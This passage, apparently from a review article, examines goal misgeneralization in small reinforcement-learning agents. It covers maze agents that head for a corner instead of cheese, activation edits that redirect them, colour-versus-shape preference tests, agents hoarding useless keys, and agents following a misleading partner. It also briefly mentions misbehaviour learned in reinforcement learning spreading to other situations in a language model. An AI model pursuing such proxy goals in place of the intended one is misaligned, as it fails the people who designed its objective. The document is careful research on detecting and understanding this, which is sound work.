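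Activations that track the cheese's location may not affect what the mouse does. To test whether they do, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze, replaced only the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze, and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the action. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

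The gap is far too large to be chance. But 11% is not zero, so the channels must also carry some information about other things, as the team acknowledges. A second measurement makes this clearer. It averages the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and includes 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
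|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's earlier location matters only for the cheese-following channels, but about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. This result is weaker than the team would have expected if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on behaviour of any kind. They also point out that the average combines a few important squares with many where little is at stake. The second point is reasonable, since the figures for decision squares look much better.

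### Redirecting the mouse

If the channels influence the mouse by marking where the cheese is, a false mark should send it to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues tested this without retraining the network. They changed one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55 at the position matching a chosen square, and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

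It didn't always work. To measure how well it did, the team removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. For a target t steps from the start, they multiplied the probabilities that the policy gave to each correct action along the shortest route and took the t-th root:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of taking the correct action aᵢ in square sᵢ. The root makes short and long routes comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

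P is a typical probability per step, not a success rate. On a route of ten steps with P = 0.647, the chance of walking straight to the target without a pause or wrong turn is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With P = 0.695, it is about 2.6%. A mouse that hesitates or turns back can still arrive, so the share of runs that reach the target may be far higher. P is still useful for comparing the edits. On a ten-step route, the seemingly small gain from editing all 11 channels doubles the chance of a perfect walk.

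Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. That is plausible, but the artificial signal might also be a poor imitation of the one real cheese produces. The team tuned its strength by hand, and the network never encountered a lone spike in one channel during training.

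The edits were less effective at sending the mouse to targets further from the route between the bottom-left and top-right corners. At every distance, they still made the mouse more likely to reach the target than it was in the unedited network, but that initial probability was lower for distant targets. Real cheese has the same limitation, since the mouse tends to ignore it when it is far from the top-right corner.

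The team had first tried another intervention. They recorded the activations at the same layer with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in most of 100 mazes. This worked even though they had computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square and then applied it wherever the mouse went. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing.

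They built a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, so the two attractions can to some extent be changed separately.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it?

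Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze without changing what it wants.

The team gave two answers. The first was that several channels mark the cheese's location, but the rest of the network uses them differently. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might then feed a slightly different cheese-seeking computation that runs under slightly different conditions. The second was that they defined "motivation" as whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese, so a channel that supplies the target is part of the motivation.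 They added that any motivation will consist of parts that don't look like motivation on their own.

The second answer is reasonable, but it settles the question by definition. The reader replied that the distinction matters in practice. In a simple agent, changing a belief about the cheese reliably changes where the agent goes. A more capable agent might act on the same false belief in many different ways, depending on its plans, so editing its beliefs would be an unreliable way to control it. Editing its values might work better. The team agreed that redirecting very advanced AI this way was not practical and said they were more interested in how motivations form.

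The experiments leave open whether channel 55 represents where the mouse believes the cheese is or where it wants to go. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), helps explain why. It describes two kinds of evidence for what an internal state represents: information, meaning what the state correlates with, and use, meaning what it causes further on. Channel 55 has both, since it correlates with the cheese's location and editing it moves the mouse. But Chalmers also cites a classic principle that a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. A single action therefore fits many pairs of belief and desire. If the edit sends the mouse to square X, the mouse may still want cheese and now believe the cheese is at X, or it may have the right belief about the cheese and now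 want to be at X. These two explanations are confounded because in training the cheese's location was always also the place to go.

Some of the team's results suggest that the cheese vector affects the mouse's belief about whether cheese is present, rather than its desire for cheese. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave as it did when the researchers hid the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of its position in the original maze. A general reduction in the desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the mouse could already detect the cheese perfectly well. The belief account is incomplete, since in at least one maze subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour.

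The failed edits point the same way. If a high value in channel 55 meant "go here", it should work about as well far from the corner as near it. If it means "there is cheese here", later layers may give distant cheese little weight, as they do with the real thing. (The top-right vector is open to the same doubt. Since it comes from a maze in which a path leads further up, it may carry the information that such a path exists, and not a stronger wish to take it.)

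To separate belief from desire, an experiment has to make the same belief call for different actions. One could train a new mouse with a coloured border around the maze. With a green border, touching the cheese earns a reward. With a red border, it incurs a penalty, and the reward is for reaching some other object. The experimenter finds the channels that follow the cheese in green mazes and then uses them to plant false cheese at a square X in both kinds:

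| Test | If the channels hold a belief about the cheese | If the channels hold the place to go |
|---|---|---|
| Green border, false cheese at X | The mouse goes to X | The mouse goes to X |
| Red border, false cheese at X | The mouse keeps away from X | The mouse goes to X |
| Red border, no edit | The channels mark the cheese | The channels mark the other object |

The square X should be on the mouse's route in the red mazes, so that avoiding it requires a visible detour. All the edits by Mini and colleagues correspond to the first row, where the two hypotheses make the same prediction.

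This experiment would answer the question for the new mouse but not necessarily for the old one. The old network's training never required it to represent "where the cheese is" separately from "where to go for cheese", so it may use a single signal for both.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) attempts a similar separation in a model that predicts where simulated agents will go. The model has separate channels for an agent's beliefs and desires, and the researchers edit one while holding the other fixed. For example, they mark an agent's destination as closed and similar places as open, without changing what the agent prefers. They then put a simulated agent in the same edited state and compare where it goes with the model's prediction. This is the right design, but the researchers built and labelled the two channels themselves, whereas in the maze network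 someone would first have to find such channels.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read a network's beliefs without editing it. They had a language model navigate a grid and trained classifiers to decode from its activations where it placed itself and the goal. They then compared its moves with both this decoded map and the real grid. The moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map, which was only roughly accurate. Applied to the mouse, the same comparison would show whether it missed the cheese because its map was wrong or went elsewhere despite a correct map. This would provide evidence of information in Chalmers's sense, but not of use.

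### Between the cheese and the action

If the location of the cheese is available halfway through the network, something after that point must turn the mouse away from it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by a single piece of wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. Its activations have a high sum when the path to the cheese leads up.

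At least, they do in mazes like those in training. The author collected 1,000 such mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and the channel's total was high. The way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of them, and the mouse went up. In another 1,000 mazes, with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, but the cheese lay that way in only 39%. In the rest, up was the way to the corner. The later layers thus treat the signal in the same way in both sets, while the signal itself has stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese. (The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese.)

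To check that the channel influences the mouse, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The outcome changed in 192 mazes and improved in 157 of those, so the improvement is real. But going up is usually a mistake in these mazes, so almost anything that weakened the mouse's tendency to go up would have helped. The edit probably removed a push in one direction rather than a desire for the corner, and it could well make the mouse do worse in mazes with the cheese at the top left.

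Together with the work of Mini and colleagues, this suggests that the network goes wrong somewhere between the middle and the last convolutional layer. There, it turns the cheese's location into directions that often lead to the corner, but nobody has traced how.

### Agents with several targets

The maze has only one target, so a network can reserve channels for it. Researchers later looked for similar channels in an agent with several targets. They found some in its first layer, but in later layers the targets shared channels. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and they trained it on a game called Heist. The agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), each of which opens a lock, and then reach a gem.

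The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and compared the activations. In the first convolutional layer, some channels specialised in one object. Five detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. But in two later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects in nearly the same pattern over time, and the level of activation indicated which object was present. To check that these channels weren't merely mixing specialised signals, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to split activations into simpler components, on the two later layers. The resulting components were shared across objects in the same way.

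Next, they put the objects in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them. It took the blue key first 93% of the time, in line with the order it had learned. Then they added the same number to every activation in one layer. When they added 4.8, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time. When they added −5.8, it went for the red key in 52% of runs and generally still navigated well.

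This looks more like a change of desire than anything in the cheese experiments, because a uniform shift contains no information about where anything is. But it could also be a change of belief. In normal play, activations around an object are strongly negative until the agent collects it, then rise to nearly zero. Raising all of them may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key and the green one is next. The agent's priorities would be unchanged, but it would be wrong about how far it had progressed. This does not explain the effect of the negative shift, which the researchers could not account for.

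The team found more direct support for the role of these negative regions by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. When the team shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whichever objects those arms held. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, unlike some other values the team tried, so this edit is less likely to have produced an artificial effect. However, most of the results come from a single version of one small network, and its differences from the cheese network could be due to its size as well as its number of targets.

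*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a similar search in a network of about five million parameters, trained to play Craftax, a game resembling Minecraft that rewards many different achievements. The author trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict from the network's activations what the agent would achieve, gather or craft next. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's observations were just as accurate, since the situation usually makes the next step obvious. This comparison is a useful check on any claim to have found a goal inside a network, because the activations a probe uses may encode only the agent's situation. The author also tried to steer the agent using the probes' results, but this failed.

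Editing the weights, the numbers set by training, worked better. The author trained copies of the agent on a single reward, such as one for hunting cows, and transferred only the weights that changed most to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original do about as well at the new task as the retrained copy. Such an edit seems closer to changing a desire, because it stays the same whatever the agent observes. But the author suspects that it mostly strengthens reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no sign of a general-purpose planner that could be given a new goal.

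## Separating an object's colour from its shape

The coin and the cheese were each confounded with a place, so experimenters could separate object from place by moving the object. Moving an object can't separate its colour from its shape. An agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line may have learned to seek yellow things or to seek lines. To test this, the experimenter replaces the line with two objects that each keep one of those features, such as a yellow gem and a red line, and records which one the agent goes to.

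The design comes from psychological studies of how children learn words. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tried it on an agent in a simulated room. During training, the word "dax" always meant a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects and no other pencils. In the test, it received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on which other words it had learned. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, as did one that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words. Only an agent that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words showed a marked preference for shape.

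### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues used the same design to study goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze, so no location could serve as a proxy. Then they put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent pursued the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

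With 102 runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. But the agent may often have been unable to see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent with no preference would choose the gem in about 65% of levels, assuming it goes to the only object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither. The trained agent's 89% is still well above 65%, but the margin is much smaller than it is over 50%. Even when the objects were visible, they were only one to four pixels in size, too small to show much shape.

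### Three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test to remove these flaws. Their mazes have 5 × 5 squares, so the shapes remain visible to the agent, and no dead ends, so it can always reach either object without crossing the other. The gem and the line come in exactly the same pure colours. These changes also cut a training run on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so the researchers could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

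They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the training seed, and tested each agent in the same 1,000 levels. To check competence, they measured how long the agents took to reach an object, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They also made one object invisible to measure how often an agent heading for the other stepped on it by accident. This happened about 20% of the time, so an agent that picks an object 80% of the time counts as fully preferring it.

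Most of the 100 agents competently chose the yellow gem over the red line, and several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. The blog version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes two fully competent agents that differ only in their training seed. Agent-3016 chooses the green line, while Agent-3472 chooses the yellow gem. With a blue line, every agent preferred the gem, though some became less competent.

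If the agents were choosing between "yellow" and "line", it should make no difference whether the line is red or green, because neither is yellow. The explanation lies in how the agent receives an image, which is as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either of those channels alone. On a black background, its choice of channel determines what it can see in a test:

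| Objects in the test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees only the gem |
| Red line and green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

Red and green are equivalent in the table, but the first 100 agents responded to them differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds caused this, because their colours are unevenly spread across the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.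 As expected from the table, agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56).

The green channel can't fully explain which object an agent chooses when it sees both. An agent that headed for anything bright in that channel would pick the green line and the yellow gem equally often, but many agents preferred the green line, which in that channel has the same shape as the line they were trained on. These agents had probably also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this for Agent-8894, which preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

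Another of their results remains unexplained. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. Perhaps some avoided the yellow line because yellow contains green. In other tests, some of the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, which the researchers think the agents may have perceived as walls.

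### Turning choices into scores

A single pair of objects can't show whether an agent ranks objects consistently, so Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours (black, red, blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond, ring). They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This made 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. The test objects also included a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had been trained on.

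To summarize the 276 results for an agent, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose A has a score of 300, B has 100 and C has 0. The agent then chooses A over B 76% of the time and B over C 64% of the time. These two figures determine how often it chooses A over C, because the odds multiply. The odds are 3.16 to 1 for A over B and 1.78 to 1 for B over C, so they are 5.62 to 1 for A over C, or 85%. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

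Reaching neither object is treated as a third option with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent is more likely to leave an object alone than to reach it. Most objects had negative scores, but agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

Brown and Young divided each agent's pairs into four parts, calculated the scores from three and used them to predict the agent's choices in the fourth. They predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including another 190 that they trained for a later analysis, many of them with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where there is no clear preference to predict.

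They then averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature. Among the agents trained in one stage, shape generally influenced choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions. While an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

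After training on a second object, agents continued to value features that had appeared only in the first stage. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second object's other feature less. For such pairs, reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

### Predicting preferences from training history

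Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from a description of the training alone. In its simplest form, the model assigns a value to each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. The model divides the increase between the object's colour and shape in proportion to how easily the network learns each one.

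The fitted model has a target of about 1.43 and feature strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Suppose all values start at zero and an agent trains on a red cross. The cross gains 1.43 × 8.9/13.4, or 0.95, and red gains 0.48. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 0.48 because it is red. Red and the diamond share the remaining 0.95, so red gains another 0.54 and the diamond gains 0.42.

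| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red diamond | After red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

This calculation reproduces all the main effects of two-stage training. The cross keeps its value, while red ends up with a higher value than it would after the second stage alone, and the diamond with a lower one. The model turns values into choices by the same kind of rule as before, with a different unit. If the two-stage agent chose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it would pick the cross 63% of the time, even though it was most recently trained on a diamond.

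The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. The full model predicted the preferred object in 79.03% of pairs, excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object. The simple form got 75.26% right, and a version that used only the last stage of training got 71.69%. Earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages seems to matter much less overall, because a version without information about the order still got 78.58% right.

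These percentages come from the same data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but overfitting is probably not a serious problem. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the model's prediction error was only about 1% higher. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than chance.

### Why the colour and shape results differ

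The agents of Langosco and colleagues followed colour and those of Brown and Young mostly followed shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, citing *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which found that networks that classify photographs prefer shape. But the agents that followed colour also have convolutional networks, as does the agent of Hill and colleagues, which preferred colour after balanced training. Hill and colleagues suggest that the photograph classifiers preferred shape because their training data contained many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) also concluded that these networks have no intrinsic preference for shape. Its networks were about equally accurate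 on ordinary images but differed widely in accuracy on negatives, which keep an object's shape and change its colours.

The training data can't explain Brown and Young's result in the same way, since their first-stage agents started from random weights and most of them saw only one kind of object. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
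|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Maze | Up to 25 × 25 squares | 5 × 5 squares | 8 × 8 squares |
| Main training objects | Yellow line | Yellow line | Crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black |
| Network | Deep, with small filters | Deep, with small filters | Three convolutional layers, the first with 8 × 8 filters |

Size probably contributed to the original result, because a shape can hardly influence an agent that sees it as one to four pixels. But size can't be the only cause, since most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in the smaller mazes, where the shapes were visible. The choice of shapes matters too. In Brown and Young's model, a cross is almost twice as strong as red, but a diamond is weaker than red. An experimenter who had tested only diamonds might have concluded that colour influences the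 agent more than shape does. The large filters in the first layer of Brown and Young's network may also help it recognize whole shapes, but nobody has tested this.

The background could be just as important. A green line on a black background doesn't appear in the red channel. Brown and Young's floor can't be black, since their agents can find black objects on it. If it is white or grey, red, blue and black crosses all look like the same dark cross in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel would treat them alike, which would look like a preference for shape. Both results could then come from agents that find their goal through one channel. Brown and Young's data may already contain a test. A green cross would not look dark in the green channel, so if this explanation is right, some agents trained on red crosses should pursue blue crosses but ignore green ones.

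### When neither option was the intended one

An agent that runs past the coin has failed by the designer's standard. But neither the yellow gem nor the red line earned any reward in training, so the training doesn't determine which is the right choice. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the agent's preference for the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant it to collect lines. Otherwise, neither choice is wrong, and the test shows whether the agent generalizes from colour or shape.

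Coherent scores show that an agent hasn't broken down in unfamiliar mazes, but an agent can be consistent without comparing its options or valuing anything in a rich sense. If a network responded more strongly to objects that more closely resembled the training object, and moved towards the strongest response, its choices would fit a set of scores very well. Brown and Young's own model works much like this, since training on one object raises the value of others according to how similar they are. The scores are useful for predicting what the agent will do with another pair of such objects, but they are little use for predicting what it would do when resemblance to the training object is a poor guide.

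The agent may also choose one object only because it can't see the other. To check this, an experimenter can offer each object alone. If the agent reaches a lone red line about as fast as a yellow one, it can see red lines, and choosing the gem over them is a real preference. If it wanders, it chose the gem only because it couldn't see the line. The experimenter should compare the agent's times with its own time in a maze where it can't see any object, rather than with a random agent's time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some agents that reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, against 96 for random movement, so these agents must have had some way of searching.

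A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter chooses which features to separate, and the agent may be using another one. The tests with green and blue lines, for example, suggested that the agent was using single channels, a possibility that "colour or shape" had left out. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a similar problem with image classifiers. The researchers trained networks on images where several cues predicted the right answer equally well, then separated the cues to see which ones the networks had used. In one case, none of the three labelled cues could fully account for the network's perfect score on images like those in training, so it had probably used another.

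### How much one agent reveals about its training method

Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 had the same training procedure but ended up with opposite preferences. Testing just one of them in a million levels would have shown its preference almost exactly, but would have led to the wrong prediction about the other. Reducing uncertainty about which preferences the procedure produces requires more training runs.

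Ritter and colleagues had already seen some of this variation. They trained 15 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate. The classifiers matched objects by shape in 63% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The researchers call this strong variability, but with 50 test cases, 5 points is only two or three cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 1,000 levels per agent, so their evidence is much stronger.

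*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in each of a range of practical applications, arbitrary choices such as the random seed could change a model's performance on specially designed stress tests without changing its ordinary test performance. This can happen even when the starting weights are the same. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained copies of a network from identical weights and varied only the order and grouping of the training images. In one set of five copies, two did substantially worse than the others on all three kinds of unfamiliar images.

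The network and the training data seem to make some outcomes more likely than others, and the seed determines which one a particular run produces. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* found that quite different types of network favoured the cues in a consistent order, and most of the first 100 maze agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, on a black background, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers were likely to find some oddities because they searched a large set of results for anything unusual. But each test used 1,000 levels, so a preference as strong as Agent-439's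 can't be a fluke of the test levels.

A small number of seeds will usually miss such agents. If n independent training runs all produce the same behaviour, one can be 95% confident that the share of runs that would behave differently is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The CoinRun result shows that ignoring the coin is typical of that training method, but with ten seeds, as many as 26% of agents could still turn out differently. That upper limit would be 3% with 100 seeds and 0.6% with 512.

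Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for their averages, since one odd agent hardly affects a pattern across 108. It is less convincing for individual agents. With another seed, the agent that preferred red objects to diamonds might have cared more about diamonds.

Averages can also hide differences between seeds. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares ways to keep a language model from carrying misbehaviour learned in reinforcement learning into other situations. The misbehaviour appeared at widely different points in training depending on the seed, which the average curves hid. Only one of the methods contained the misbehaviour with every seed.

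## Making a useful object or cue useless

A proxy can also be something that helped the agent in training, such as a key that unlocked something or a companion that showed it where to go. To test for such a proxy, the experimenter leaves the object or companion in place but makes it useless, then checks whether the agent still pursues or follows it.

If an agent still pursues an object or follows a cue that has been made useless, there are at least three possible explanations, which could also explain why someone carries an umbrella on a dry day. The agent may have come to value a means as a goal in itself, just as the person may like having an umbrella in any weather. It may be relying on a poor cue for the intended goal, just as the person may only want to stay dry but have read a wrong forecast. Or it may be acting out of habit, responding to a familiar sight regardless of what the response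 achieves, just as the person may take the umbrella from the stand by the door every morning without thinking. Only the first explanation clearly means that the agent has the wrong goal.

Further tests can separate these explanations. Someone who trusted the wrong forecast will leave the umbrella at home once they hear the right one. Someone acting from habit won't fetch it if it is in the attic. Someone who likes umbrellas will fetch it from the attic even when they know it won't rain. An experimenter can likewise give the agent better information, make the object harder to reach, or both.

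### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues built a version of Barnett's maze in which the agent picks up a key by touching it, and the keys it holds appear in the top-right corner of the screen. As in Barnett's proposal, only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

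But an agent whose only goal was to open chests could have done the same, because training never required it to recognize a surplus key. Suppose a training level starts with K keys and 2K chests. Each opened chest uses up one key, so after j openings there are K − j keys left, including those the agent holds, and 2K − j chests. There are always K more chests than keys, so every key can be used to open a chest. A test level has more keys than chests from the start, but to notice this the agent would have to compare the two numbers, which it never needed to do in training.

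Training also penalized the agent only slightly for delay. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 30-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of the last chest by about 3%.

Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen and left the remaining chests closed, which suggests something other than a failure to count. The agent already had these keys and could have used them to open the chests, so a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key explains this behavior better than a goal of opening chests or owning keys. The habit may have done little harm in training, where chests were plentiful and the agent probably never held many keys for long.

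Langosco and colleagues report that the agent's average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but they don't count the surplus keys it took. That count would be more informative than the average reward, especially alongside the counts for the two hand-written agents that Barnett had proposed as a comparison.

Shah and colleagues studied a similar case with better controls. In their grid world, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which there were almost always monsters around, and then let them run for 200 steps. In these longer runs, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless.

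Agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the 200-step agents picked up shields at about the rate of a random agent, which provides a baseline for accidental pickups. Shah and colleagues place the short-episode agents' behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters, so "the agent values shields" is too simple a description.

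To find out whether an agent values keys, one could train a new one in mazes of two colours. In blue mazes, chests need keys. In red mazes, they open without keys, and there are no keys to be found. The test is a red maze with keys in it, some of them at the end of long side passages. An agent that wants keys only for opening chests should go straight to the chests, since it has learned that they open by themselves in red mazes. One with a simple habit might pick up the keys it passes, while one that values keys should also make the long detours. (A habit flexible enough to find its way to distant keys would be hard to distinguish from a goal, and for most purposes the difference would hardly matter.)

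### A partner that leads the wrong way

Following a partner through coloured spheres helped Shah and colleagues' agent in training, because the correct order of the five spheres was different in every episode and watching an expert saved the agent from finding it by trial and error. The expert sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the order and continue alone. It earned rewards only for its own visits to the right spheres, not for following. However, a separate part of the training taught the network to predict where the partner was, which may have made the partner more prominent in its computations.

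In the test, the misleading partner stayed for the whole episode. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and, across 100 random seeds, did far worse than a random policy, which usually earns 0 or 1. Other researchers had trained the agent to study how agents learn from each other, and Shah and colleagues had not designed it to fail this way.

The agent could also observe its own past rewards, so it had evidence that its partner was wrong. This makes it harder to argue that the agent was pursuing the right order but relying on a poor cue. Relying on a partner was sensible at first, because the expert was always right in training. But an agent that was pursuing the right order and understood penalties should have relied on its partner less after a few wrong spheres.

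It is less clear that the agent understood penalties. It would rarely have incurred any while it followed an expert closely, so it may never have learned what a penalty implies about a partner. Shah and colleagues argue that realizing the mistake would be straightforward in principle, but that does not show that this network could.

A simple check would be to run the agent with no partner and see whether it tries a different sphere after a penalty. If it does, it can learn from the penalty but fails to when there is someone to follow. If it doesn't, it may lack a skill that the intended goal requires, and the result might then count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

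It also seems unlikely that the agent valued only the partner's company, since it kept visiting spheres after the expert vanished. But training also rewarded it for visiting spheres after the expert vanished, so it could have learned two separate routines, one for when it has a partner and one for when it doesn't.

Adding a second partner could show whether the agent's goal is to follow a partner or whether it uses the partner as a guide. One partner visits the spheres in the right order and the other in a wrong order, and the agent starts next to the one using the wrong order. An agent that uses partners as guides and understands penalties should switch partners after a few mistakes, while one whose only goal is to follow someone has no reason to switch. The agent would first need practice with two reliable partners, so that having two does not in itself confuse it.

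### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles to return a ball, and each scores a point when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins, so the final difference in points lies between −21 and 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on Pong can rely on the opponent's paddle to position their own.

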